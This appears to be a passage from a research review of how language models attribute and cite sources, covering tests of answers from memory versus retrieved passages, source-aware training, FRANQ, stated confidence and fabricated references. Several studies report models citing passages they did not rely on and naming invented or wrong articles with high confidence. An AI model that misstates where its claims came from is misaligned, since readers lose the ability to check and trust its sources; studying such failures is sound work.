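The second method, described earlier, tests the answer itself. Abbas and colleagues put a false date or number in the passages. When the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, a Qwen model correctly answered from memory that it began in 1037, but cited two of the passages as the source. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the same model answered 1967, and its citation correctly identified where that absurd date came from.

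A reader can't tell from a citation which of these has happened. Abbas and colleagues tested six models, and in the four larger ones, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

The share of claims from memory depends on how far the researchers move the date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
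| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Models reject implausible dates more often, which is often sensible, so the test partly measures resistance to bad evidence, as Abbas and colleagues point out. The smallest change to the date gives the best estimate of how often models ignore a believable page. That estimate applies only when the page contradicts the model's memory. In ordinary use the page and the memory usually agree, and both may contribute to the answer, in which case it has no single origin.

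Small mistakes in editing the passages can also distort the results. Abbas and colleagues first changed the passages' text but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

A model that knows a fact won't necessarily answer from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could give the true value for 220 of the claims without any passages, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. In about a quarter of the records, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave the false value but also objected to it. For example, it wrote that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired on 20 December 2029, the year given in the edited passages, and then warned that this "could be an error in the provided information". Such an answer is more useful because it lets the reader separate confidence in the claim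 from confidence about what the source says.

Automatic support checks were no better than chance at detecting which claims came from memory, with an average AUROC of 0.51. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model citing passages that match its answer when it answers from memory. That is a good reason to expect support checks to fail in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the true value from every passage. The checker should have detected that the cited passages gave a different date. It failed to measure support, a problem that also affects other automatic judges.

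### Asking the model

A simpler approach is to ask the model where it got its answer. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues did this in *Context or Knowledge* (2026) with four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a simple question, and reported whether the answer came from the document or its own knowledge. When the document gave Paris as the capital of France, the models attributed the answer to the document. When the document was about something else, they answered "Paris" and attributed the answer to their own knowledge.

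The researchers wanted to know what these reports were based on. As a model processes text, it stores an internal record of each token, called a cache, which it uses when it writes later tokens. After the model had answered, the researchers removed or replaced the document's part of the cache, and the report never changed. They then replaced the part for the question and answer with the part from a run that had the same question and answer but a different document, and the report switched every time. The models must therefore keep some trace of how they processed the question and base their reports on that trace.

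This does not make the reports accurate. The trace may record only that a supporting document was available, and a model that knows the capital of France could still have answered from memory. The experiment also included only runs where the model first gave the expected answer and report, so it can't show how often such reports are right.

Other researchers look for the same information without asking the model. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can use a model's internal states to detect whether an answer relied on the context or on memory. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares internal states for documents in the training data with those for documents outside it, but cautions that the average differences this reveals don't identify the source of any individual answer.

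### When origin matters to a reader

Readers who only want to know whether a claim is true need only a page they trust that supports it. If the Eiffel Tower's official website gives 15 May 1889 as the tower's opening date, it doesn't matter to them whether the model got the date there or from its training data.

A claim's origin matters when the document is supposed to override the model's memory. Suppose a hospital gives a model its current guidelines on drug doses, but the model answers from memory. As long as the guidelines match its training data, the model will seem reliable, and the guidelines will support every claim that cites them. When the hospital changes a dose, the model may give the old one and cite the new guidelines. Wallat and colleagues name medicine and law as fields where origin matters, because the documents in these fields are so complex that it is hard to check whether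 they support a claim.

Whether a claim came from the cited page can also affect how strongly that page supports it. In an invented example, each of five independent pages has a 60% chance of repeating a claim if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. A reader who is 50% confident in the claim and finds it on a page chosen in advance should become 86% confident. If the model instead starts with the claim and cites whichever page agrees, it will find at least one supporting page for 99% of true claims and 41% of false ones. The reader's confidence should then rise only to 71%, even though the page is the same.

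The last case is correction. If a page is wrong, its owner can fix it, but this will not change a claim the model learned in training. Someone trying to remove the error needs to know where the model got it.

### Source memory in people and models

People also remember facts without remembering where they learned them. Psychologists use the term source monitoring for how people judge where a memory came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) presents a framework for these judgments and relates it to eyewitness testimony, to the mixing of fiction into fact, and to cryptomnesia, in which someone mistakes a remembered idea for a new one of their own. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Source Monitoring* gives everyday examples, such as telling a joke to the person you heard it from, or not knowing whether you read about an alien invasion in a tabloid or a news magazine. Forgetting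 where you read the invasion story should also change how much you believe it.

According to the framework, people infer a memory's source from its qualities. Memories of things they saw or heard tend to have more sensory detail, and memories of things they imagined tend to have more traces of the thinking that produced them. Telling the two apart is called reality monitoring, and Ranjan and colleagues adapted a test of it for language models in July 2026. In the word-pair task described earlier, a model has to say whether it or the user supplied the second word of each pair.

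In the first experiment, this question came immediately after each pair. All six models recognised their own words every time, since the word was still in the conversation. Their accuracy on the user's words varied. Llama 3.3 70B scored 94% or 100% depending on the format, while Gemma 3 12B scored only 48% in one format. Many errors began before the question about the source, when a model wrote a different word instead of copying the user's.

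In the second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before the questions began. They were now better at recognising the user's words than their own. The averages given earlier, 66% and 48%, combine runs with and without feedback, in which the researchers told the model after each response whether it was right:

| | User's words | Model's own words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
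| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models tended to say that the user had supplied a word, even when they had supplied it themselves. People show a similar bias in comparable tasks. After correcting for this bias, the researchers found that most of the models could hardly tell the two sources apart. Feedback made the models more accurate on their own words and less accurate on the user's, but barely changed their average accuracy.

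Results varied widely between models. With feedback, Gemma 3 12B began to give systematically reversed answers. Llama 3.3 70B, the best at telling the sources apart, improved slightly on the shorter list, from the equivalent of an unbiased judge with about 84% accuracy to one with about 87%. But its confidence became misleading, with wrong judgments usually getting higher confidence than right ones (AUROC 0.34). This happened because its confidence differed between the two kinds of words. Among the user's words alone, confidence tracked accuracy better with feedback than without it. But a program that accepted every source judgment above a fixed confidence would still tend to keep the wrong ones.

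These results come from six open models, four of which are versions of Gemma 3, and none is close to the leading models of late 2026. The task, remembering who supplied a single word, tests memory of a conversation rather than of training data, and is much simpler than remembering which of several documents reported a trial result. The findings are most relevant to long conversations, where a model might mistake its own earlier guess for something the user told it.

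### Training models to remember sources

A model that cites from memory must have learned which document a fact came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to teach this directly. They created 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each document an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the documents and their identifiers. They then used half of the documents to train it to answer questions and cite the identifiers, and tested it on the other half.

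Putting the identifier once at the end of each document did not work. The model learned to produce the identifier after a whole document, but the test required it after a single fact. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and gave the right document for 47.3% of those, so it got both the fact and the source right for about 42% of all questions.

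Khalifa and colleagues also found that the two kinds of memory respond differently to training. Repeating facts in other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations. Shuffling the sentences within each document, so that the model saw the same facts and identifier in several orders, improved both.

Because the people were invented and each fact appeared in only one document, the document that supported an answer was also its origin. An answer's origin is harder to trace in real training data, where the same fact may appear in thousands of documents and in many wordings.

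Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, extended the approach to Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, along with a set of fictional documents. Their method, called active indexing, has six steps:

1. Give each document a unique title to serve as its identifier.
2. Use a language model to write source-to-fact examples. Each one names a title and asks about something in that document, and the answer gives the details.
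3. Write fact-to-source examples. Each one combines passages from two to four related documents into a question and an answer, with a title after every factual claim.
4. Continue training the model on the documents and the examples. The examples contained 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times as many as the documents.
5. Train the model further on a small set of questions with cited answers.
6. When the model answers a new question, allow it to cite only titles that are in the collection.

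They compared this with passive indexing, which simply adds the title after each section of a document. The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-7B on SciQAG, a set of questions about scientific papers, and RepliQA, the questions about fictional documents:

| Training | SciQAG: answers | SciQAG: citation precision | RepliQA: answers | RepliQA: citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited answers only (step 5) | 65.9 | 0.6 | 24.2 | 0.9 |
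| Passive indexing | 65.7 | 2.4 | 24.8 | 2.4 |
| Active, source to fact | 65.6 | 23.6 | 30.3 | 12.6 |
| Active, fact to source | 66.5 | 30.8 | 29.1 | 21.6 |
| Active, both directions | 66.6 | 32.6 | 31.9 | 24.4 |

The SciQAG answer score is a rating by GPT-4.1, rescaled from a five-point scale. Citation precision on both sets is the percentage of citations that name the one document the question was based on.

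On SciQAG, active indexing raised citation precision from 2.4 to 32.6, while the answer score rose only from 65.7 to 66.6. A model can therefore become much better at naming sources with little improvement in its answers. The restriction to real titles does not explain the gain, since it applied to every row of the table.

Passive indexing failed for the same reason that putting the identifier at the end of the document failed in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment. After many repetitions, a passively trained model could name the titles of 75% of the fictional documents when given their full text, but only 6% when given a question and its own answer to it. With active indexing, the figures were 95% and 54%.

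The model could still have been guessing titles from the topic. To test this, Huang and colleagues grouped RepliQA questions by how closely the correct title resembled the question and answer, compared with all the other titles. Citation precision was 56% in the easiest group and 40% in the hardest, where hundreds of other titles were typically a closer match. Guessing from the topic helped, but the model had also learned real links between facts and documents.

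Guessing the source from the topic is easier on Wikipedia because most titles name the article's subject. In a preliminary test, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 35% of trivia questions correctly, but 60% of its citations were right, so it could often name the right article without knowing the fact.

The SciQAG result is weaker evidence about where the answers came from. Qwen scored 65.9 on the answers before it had trained on the papers with their titles, so it must have learned most of what it needed earlier, perhaps from these papers or others. Active indexing then taught it which title to attach. RepliQA tests this better because its documents are fictional and newer than the model's original training data. The answer score there rose from 24.2 to 31.9, so at least some of the answers came from the documents.

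### What GPT-4.1's zero means

Huang and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 three examples of cited answers and asked it the SciQAG questions. It scored 93.0 on the answers but 0.0 on citation precision. GPT-4.1 answered well without citing the expected sources, though the sources it did cite were not necessarily all invented or irrelevant.

The scoring accepted only one paper per question, so if GPT-4.1 cited a different paper that reported the same finding, the citation counted as wrong. Huang and colleagues found that 7% of their best Qwen model's answers on RepliQA cited a document that supported the answer but was not the expected one. The share could be higher for scientific papers, which often repeat one another's findings.

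GPT-4.1 also had to write titles freely, so it could give a title that was slightly wrong or did not exist. Software prevented this in the Qwen models by limiting them to titles in the collection. However, the restriction alone helped little, since Qwen scored only 0.6 with it before indexing.

The other question sets suggest that the availability of familiar titles matters more. On ASQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, GPT-4.1 had a citation precision of 23.0, compared with 30.9 for the actively indexed Qwen model. On a set based on web pages, GPT-4.1 again scored 0.0. On both sets, a citation to any document in the collection that supports the claim counts as correct, so the rule of one paper per question can't explain the second zero. Many of the web pages had no stable title, and Huang and colleagues had used a language model to name some of them, so GPT-4.1 had no way to know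 those names.

### Recall without confidence

Active indexing teaches a model to recall sources, but not to estimate whether it has recalled the right one. The fact-to-source examples put a title after every factual claim, so the model gets no practice at leaving a claim uncited when it doesn't know the source. About two thirds of the Qwen model's citations on SciQAG did not match the expected paper, and these looked the same as the citations that did match.

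Restricting the model to real titles can even make its mistakes harder to notice. When the model can't recall the source, it can't invent one, so it cites a real document that may have nothing to do with the claim. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a model gave a good answer about why online communities decline as they grow, but cited a document about the far right in Canada. A reader who looked up the title would find that it exists. Warning that reader would require a separate estimate of how likely the citation is to be right. Huang and colleagues leave this for future work and propose a system that cites from memory when its confidence is high and searches when it is not.

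## How often truth and sourcing fail together

In the invented example of 100 claims, learning that a source was bad lowered the chance that the claim was true from 85% to 75%. To find the real figures for a model, researchers need to label every claim both for whether it is true and for whether its source is good. Most studies collect only one of these labels.

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a test of AI tools for legal research, came close to measuring how often truth and sourcing fail together. Its annotators judged whether each answer was correct, and separately whether the cited law supported it. An answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, for example, would be correct but "misgrounded" if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. But the annotators checked the sources of correct answers only, so the study can't show whether bad sources are more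 common among false answers. Its headline rates also combine the two failures. The one-third "hallucination" rate for Westlaw's tool counts both false answers and true ones that cite the wrong case.

Truth is often harder to label than sourcing. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports in their own fields, and hid among them some claims whose correct label was already known. The specialists labeled only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly at first, but reached 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing evidence from AI checkers.

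Partial counts show that the two failures often occur separately. *FActScore* (2023) found that in answers from the search engine Perplexity, 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported had a citation, compared with 37.6% of the unsupported ones. A citation was therefore almost no evidence that a sentence was true, though this count ignored citation quality. *Cite Pretrain* reports that training improved a model's citations far more than its answers, and that 6.2% of one model's answers cited the right document but were wrong.

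In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six AI systems judged whether earlier papers had already studied a research question. They often exaggerated how closely a paper matched. Depending on the system, 58% to 90% of these errors were in answers that acknowledged the question was open. An answer can therefore get the main point right while misdescribing a paper. But telling whether the errors made a wrong conclusion more likely would require the same percentage for accurate descriptions.

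### Wrong papers in biomedical answers

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) directly tested the link between citations and answers. Three open models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) answered unsolved biomedical questions, such as whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. Before answering, they could use ten research tools, including PubMed and a clinical trials register, for up to ten rounds.

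The models rarely invented references. Of 4,863 citations, about 35 (0.7%) had an identifier that did not resolve. For 4,649 of the real citations, GLM-5.1 compared the claim with the title and abstract of the cited record. It rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. Jeong calls the last group wrong-paper citations.

In one case, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic disease. The claim was roughly correct and the model named the right trial, but the PubMed number it gave belonged to an eye study that doesn't mention vaccines.

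The 15.9% figure is rough. Claude Opus 4.7, judging the same population of citations, put the rate at 10.6%, and non-experts who checked a sample flagged fewer than the AI judges did. Both judges ranked the models in the same order, from DeepSeek-V4 (best) to GLM-5.1 (worst), although GLM-5.1 was judging its own citations and had only 97 of them.

To test whether wrong papers go with badly supported answers, Jeong used a checklist written for each question. One type of item, "must_ground", names a claim the answer has to back with real evidence, such as a paper, a trial or a tool result. For the Alzheimer's question, the answer had to cite real preclinical studies.

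Jeong compared this criterion with the citation audit across 879 answers and found no detectable link. The risk ratio comparing answers with and without a wrong-paper citation was 1.07 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.31), where 1 would mean that both groups met the criterion equally often.

### Why the null result does not show independence

The criterion measures only sourcing. The questions have no known answers, and Jeong doesn't say whether the models' statements were true. The test therefore compares two measures of sourcing and can't provide P(T given not V), the chance that a claim with a bad source is true.

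The checklist judge saw the answer and the tool calls, while the citation audit compared claims with the cited records. A judge could reasonably have passed the vaccine answer, because the model named the right trial and got only the number wrong.

Another problem is that Jeong matched the two measures by answer, not by claim. An answer could make a false claim with a bad citation and a true claim with a good one. Truth and sourcing would go together in both claims, but the answer would still count as one that met the criterion despite a bad citation. Among the answers that met the criterion despite a wrong-paper citation, 73% also had a citation that supported the claim it was attached to.

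The number of citations could also hide a link. Suppose that each citation independently has a 16% chance of being to the wrong paper and a 37% chance of supporting its claim:

| Citations in the answer | At least one wrong paper | At least one supporting paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 60% |
| 8 | 75% | 98% |

Answers with many citations would usually contain both good and bad ones. In a mix of short and long answers, bad citations would therefore tend to appear alongside good ones, which could cancel out a real tendency for careless answers to have more bad citations.

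Jeong repeated the test with a stricter criterion that required at least one supporting citation. The risk ratio was 1.06 (interval 0.99 to 1.13). The odds ratio was 1.33 (interval 0.93 to 1.89), so a substantial link is still possible. Both estimates are above 1, and the number of citations would push them in that direction. Jeong therefore describes independence as not refuted, rather than established.

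A checker needs to test each citation separately, because an answer can pass a test of its overall grounding and still cite an unrelated paper.

### Faithful claims and true claims

When a system retrieves documents before it answers, researchers can ask whether its claims are faithful to those documents as well as whether they are true. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define the two standards for a whole answer:

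- Under the faithfulness standard, an answer is a hallucination if the reference text fails to support any claim in it.
- Under the factual standard, an answer is a hallucination if any claim contradicts the reference, or if it makes a specific claim that is false.

Checking an answer for truth and checking it for faithfulness to a reference give the same result when the answer is wrong, or when it is right but adds a false detail. The results differ when the answer adds a true detail that the reference leaves out. In tests on 900 answers that people had labelled for factual errors, automatic labelling based on faithfulness often marked such additions as hallucinations. AI judges usually came closer to the human labels when told to look for factual errors instead.

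If a researcher labels claims true or false by whether the retrieved text supports them, every unsupported claim counts as false, even if it is true. Truth and sourcing will then appear to fail together, regardless of how often they actually do.

*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* avoids this by labelling truth and sourcing separately. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues collected long answers to 76 questions from four small open models, giving each model three Wikipedia passages per question. They took 44 of the questions from an existing dataset, choosing those that had produced the most hallucinated claims, and used GPT-4 to write the other 32, such as "How does solar power generate electricity?" A version of GPT-4o with web search labelled each claim, and people rechecked every claim it labelled false or unverifiable.

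For Llama 3B, 91.0% of the claims were true but only 37.3% were faithful to the passages. These totals limit how often unfaithful claims could be wrong. At most 9.0% of all claims were false or unverifiable, and 62.6% were unfaithful. Even if every false or unverifiable claim was also unfaithful, 53.6% of all claims would still be true and unfaithful, so at least 86% of the unfaithful claims were true.

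That figure would probably be lower in many real systems. The models were told to take half their claims from the passages and half from their own knowledge, and many of the questions were about common processes. A model told to use only the passages might depart from them mainly when it makes a mistake.

### FRANQ's formula

Fadeeva and colleagues use the distinction to estimate truth with a method they call FRANQ. For a claim c and retrieved passages r, it calculates

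P(c is true) = P(c is faithful to r) × P(c is true, given that it is faithful) + P(c is unfaithful to r) × P(c is true, given that it is unfaithful)

The formula is exact, but each of its three parts has to be estimated. For long answers, FRANQ uses these estimators:

1. AlignScore, a small language model trained to judge factual consistency, estimates the probability that the passages support the claim.
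2. Max Claim Probability estimates truth for a faithful claim. It multiplies the probabilities that the answering model gave to the claim's tokens when it had both the question and the passages.
3. Parametric Knowledge estimates truth for an unfaithful claim. It removes the passages, runs the same words through the model again and multiplies the new token probabilities.

For short answers, FRANQ still uses AlignScore but replaces the other two estimators. Both replacements measure how much the model's answers disagree when it is asked the same question several times. For faithful answers, FRANQ uses semantic entropy, which groups the responses by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. For unfaithful answers, it uses a score calculated from the similarity between every pair of responses.

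A product of token probabilities can't be used directly as a probability of truth, because it shrinks as a claim gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of only 0.35. FRANQ therefore uses isotonic regression, which finds the share of labeled claims that are true at each level of the raw score, with the only constraint that a higher raw score can never convert to a lower probability.

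The main version of FRANQ fits separate conversions for faithful and unfaithful claims, because the same raw score can mean different things in the two groups. AlignScore needs no conversion, because its ECE against the faithfulness labels was already 0.05 and recalibrating it made FRANQ worse at ranking claims.

One claim in the dataset was that the best time to harvest chestnuts is during the 10–30 day ripening window. The retrieved passage gave the ripening period but did not call it the best time to harvest, and AlignScore gave the claim 0.61. The remaining numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the raw product is 0.35 with the passages and 0.10 without them, and that calibration converts these to 0.96 and 0.80:

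| | Faithful part | Unfaithful part | P(true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.61 × 0.35 | 0.39 × 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Calibrated scores | 0.61 × 0.96 | 0.39 × 0.80 | 0.90 |

Both calculations treat the claim as 61% likely to be faithful. Calibration changes only how likely it is to be true in each case.

### How much the two-part estimate helps

Fadeeva and colleagues tested FRANQ on the long answers and on four sets of short questions: TriviaQA, SimpleQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. One of their measures, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), shows how well a score picks out false claims when a user discards up to half of the claims, lowest scores first. The PRR is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

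| Answers | Model | AlignScore alone | Best single score | FRANQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Llama 3B | 0.108 | 0.207 | 0.223 |
| Long | Falcon 3B | 0.233 | 0.258 | 0.354 |
| Long | Llama 8B | 0.119 | 0.138 | 0.184 |
| Long | Gemma 4B | 0.058 | 0.216 | 0.208 |
| Short | Llama 3B | 0.207 | 0.525 | 0.541 |
| Short | Falcon 3B | 0.372 | 0.464 | 0.477 |
| Short | Llama 8B | 0.224 | 0.532 | 0.540 |
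| Short | Gemma 12B | 0.158 | 0.261 | 0.283 |

The AlignScore column is the most direct evidence on whether truth and sourcing fail together. Its values are all above zero, so claims that the passages supported tended to be true more often. But the link was weak, and in every row some other single score predicted truth better.

FRANQ beat the best single score by a modest 0.008 to 0.022 on short answers. This comparison puts FRANQ at a disadvantage, since the best single score differs from row to row and a user wouldn't know in advance which to pick. But the researchers chose FRANQ's estimators partly by how well they performed, which may inflate its results.

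The results for long answers are less certain because false claims were rare. The test sets for Llama 8B and Gemma 4B each had 500 claims, and probably fewer than 30 of those were false. When the researchers calibrated both parts of FRANQ on all the claims together, its PRR rose to 0.401 for Gemma 4B but fell to −0.047 for Llama 8B.

Rare errors also make the calibration results look better than they are. The main version had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 on Llama 3B's long answers, compared with 0.44 without calibration. But about 94% of the verifiable claims were true, so a method that assigned every claim 94% confidence would also have had a very low ECE.

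### When the passages are false

To test the effect of unreliable passages, Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite half of them with plausible errors, such as a changed date, person or place. Llama 3B then answered the short questions from the altered passages.

AlignScore's PRR fell from 0.207 to about zero, so it was no better than a random order at finding false answers. This is expected, since an answer that repeats a false passage is perfectly faithful to it. Parametric Knowledge, which ignores the passages, improved from 0.247 to 0.412. It was also the best estimator of whether a faithful claim was true, because a low probability for the claim from the model's memory is some evidence that the passage is wrong.

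FRANQ reached 0.478, slightly above the best single score (0.447). To handle false passages well, however, it needed Parametric Knowledge in the faithful part of its formula instead of semantic entropy, which it normally uses there for short answers. Someone running a real system would have to suspect the passages were unreliable before making this change. The method also depends on the model's knowledge of the subject. If a passage gives a false result for an obscure trial, the model may have no knowledge that conflicts with it.

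Replacing half of the passages with unrelated ones, by contrast, left AlignScore's PRR close to its ordinary value, at 0.234. Unlike false passages, which can support the wrong answer, unrelated ones seldom support any answer.

### The number FRANQ does not report

FRANQ uses faithfulness only to estimate the probability that a claim is true, and the reader sees only that probability. The chestnut claim had a 61% chance of being faithful and a 90% chance of being true. Suppose another claim has only a 10% chance of being faithful, but an 89% chance of being true if it is unfaithful and 96% if it is faithful. Its chance of being true is also about 90% (0.10 × 0.96 + 0.90 × 0.89 ≈ 0.90). A reader who sees 90% beside both claims can't tell that the passages are far more likely to support the first.

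The two probabilities need different evidence and separate reporting. On Llama 3B's long answers, AlignScore separated faithful claims from unfaithful ones with an AUROC of 0.86. Parametric Knowledge scored 0.27, far below chance, because the claims to which the model assigned high probability without the passages tended to be ones the passages did not support. Among the unfaithful claims, however, Parametric Knowledge was better at ranking true claims above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.48 for AlignScore.

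Reporting AlignScore's number next to the final number would help, but it would not measure confidence in the claim's source. AlignScore compares a claim with all the retrieved passages together, so a claim can score highly even if the model cites the wrong passage.

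## Whether a model's confidence reveals a bad source

If a model sounded less sure when its citation was wrong, a reader who couldn't open the source would have some warning. Researchers have tested three signals of a model's confidence: the confidence it states when asked, the consistency of its answers to a repeated question, and its internal activity as it processes text. Most of these tests compared the signal with the truth of an answer, and only a few compared it with the quality of a source.

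### Stated confidence

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, has 99 articles, and the web is full of text about it. Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law is newer and has 43. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, wrote 60 questions about each law and put them to three free models in Arabic and English in July 2026. For each law:

- 24 questions asked which article governs a matter, such as sending personal data abroad.
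- 18 asked whether a particular article covers a particular subject, and half of these named the wrong article.
- 18 were traps with no valid answer.

One trap question was which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach. No article does, because the deadline appears only in separate regulations. Another was about Article 32, which a later decree repealed. The models could always answer that no such article exists or that they were unsure, instead of citing an article.

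| Model | Right article, GDPR | Right article, Saudi law |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40% |

The language of the question made no consistent difference. On the trap questions, the models correctly declined to name an article 89% of the time for the GDPR but only 50% of the time for the Saudi law. Usage limits meant that only 372 of the 720 planned answers were collected. Only 55 of these came from Gemini, so its figures are the least certain.

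The 90 fabrications Alrajeh counted had a mean stated confidence of 0.91, compared with 0.95 for correct answers. Of the 90, 82 (91.1%) had a confidence of at least 0.8, so someone who checked only the citations below 0.8 would have missed them. Other kinds of mistake, such as declining to answer an answerable question, had lower confidence and brought the average for all wrong answers down to 0.84.

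Some of the citations Alrajeh counts as "fabrications" are misattributions, because they cite real articles about something else. On answerable questions about the Saudi law, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. Checking that the cited article exists would not catch these errors, so a useful check has to compare the article's text with the question.

The benchmark also can't separate confidence in a claim from confidence in its source. "Article 29 governs transfers abroad" is a claim about what a source contains, so it is true exactly when the citation is correct. The model may have had strong evidence that the law regulates transfers and weak evidence for the number 29, but it could give only one figure for both. Asking for separate confidence figures for the rule and the article number would show whether the 0.91 applied mainly to the rule.

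Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters how confident they were in their answers. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, which means a fabrication usually had a higher stated confidence than a correct answer.

Their fabrications came mostly from questions about things that do not exist. Of their 200 test questions, 100 had known answers. The rest fell into four groups of 25:

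- fictional people and papers
- fictional historical events
- future, private or impossible matters
- fabricated citations.

In one example, someone asks what "Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study" concluded about mitochondrial decay, and the model has to decide whether there was such a study. Usually, though, a bad citation arises when the model itself supplies the reference. Only 25 questions, plus some of those about fictional papers, concern sources. Mason and Anand don't report the AUROC by question type, so their result doesn't show that confidence is inverted for sources.

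The inversion itself is also in some doubt. Mason and Anand describe scoring signals by how well they separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A model that is sure a fictional treaty never existed is right, but its high confidence on an unanswerable question would lower the score. Such answers must have been common, because the models handled 75.8% of all questions correctly, which is possible only if they were right on at least half of the unanswerable ones. If Mason and Anand scored stated confidence the same way as the other signals, some of the inversion came from justified confidence.

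They also prove that no model responding only to the question can be honest both in a world where Yamamoto's study exists and in one where it doesn't. To be honest, the model must give the study's conclusion with a probability of at least 1 − ε in the first world and decline with a probability of at least 1 − ε in the second. The proof assumes the same model in both worlds, so it would need both probabilities at once, and they add up to more than 1 if ε is below 0.5. In practice, the training text would differ, and a model trained on papers that discuss the study could respond differently from one that was not.

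Stated confidence did much better in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, September 2026). DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and stated its confidence in each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with Wikipedia. The researchers reviewed the 20 claims it marked as contradicted and overturned 15 of those labels, which left 83 supported claims, 5 false ones and 12 that Wikipedia could not settle. The AUROC was 0.884.

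There were only five false claims, so each accounts for a fifth of that figure. If the model had given one of them the highest confidence in the set, the AUROC could have fallen to about 0.68. The same paper reported even better discrimination on 99 trivia questions (0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet), but DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet only eight. Rewording the request for a confidence rating also moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. None of these claims or answers cited a source, so the good results are evidence only about truth confidence.

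Two other studies suggest why stated confidence might miss a bad reference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) argues that, in the models and task it covers, stated confidence acts as a yes-or-no filter on whether the output is plausible. An invented article with a real journal and likely authors would pass such a filter. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that stated confidence follows the model's decision to answer or abstain. After the researchers removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain, the remainder predicted abstention better than correctness in all eight comparisons. In several of them, answers with a lower remainder were more likely to be right. If so, a model that has named an article will tend to report high confidence in it, whatever its grounds for choosing it.

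### Asking again who wrote it

An early alternative was to question the model about the reference. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, borrowed the idea from detectives who interview witnesses separately and compare the details. Their method works as follows:

1. Ask a model for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics.
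2. Search the web for each exact title, and label it as invented if the search finds nothing.
3. Ask the model ten times whether the title exists, and record the share of "yes" answers. This is the direct test.
4. In three separate sessions, ask the model who wrote it.
5. Have the model estimate how far each pair of author lists overlaps, and take the average. This is the indirect test.

The first two steps create the titles and the labels, and the others produce the scores. Nobody has to tell the model who the real authors are, because the indirect test measures only whether its answers agree with each other. For example, a model confirmed that a paper called "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed, but named entirely different authors in separate sessions.

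GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles. The indirect test separated the invented titles from the real ones with an AUROC of 0.878, and the best wording of the direct test reached 0.887. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the indirect test worked better than any single direct question. Combining the two kinds of test gave the best results for every model, though none of the tests worked well on the smallest models.

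The direct result can be consistent with the later finding that GPT-5.6 Luna caught only about a quarter of fake references, because that model gave a single verdict on each reference and wrongly flagged very few real ones. A score based on ten answers lets a user choose a stricter cut-off, which catches more fakes but also flags more real references.

The indirect test fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The opposite error occurs when a paper is real but the model can't recall its authors. This could be common, since Topaz and colleagues found that models got the full author list right in only about half of their verifiable references. Even a perfect version of the test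 would show only that a source exists, not that it supports the claim.

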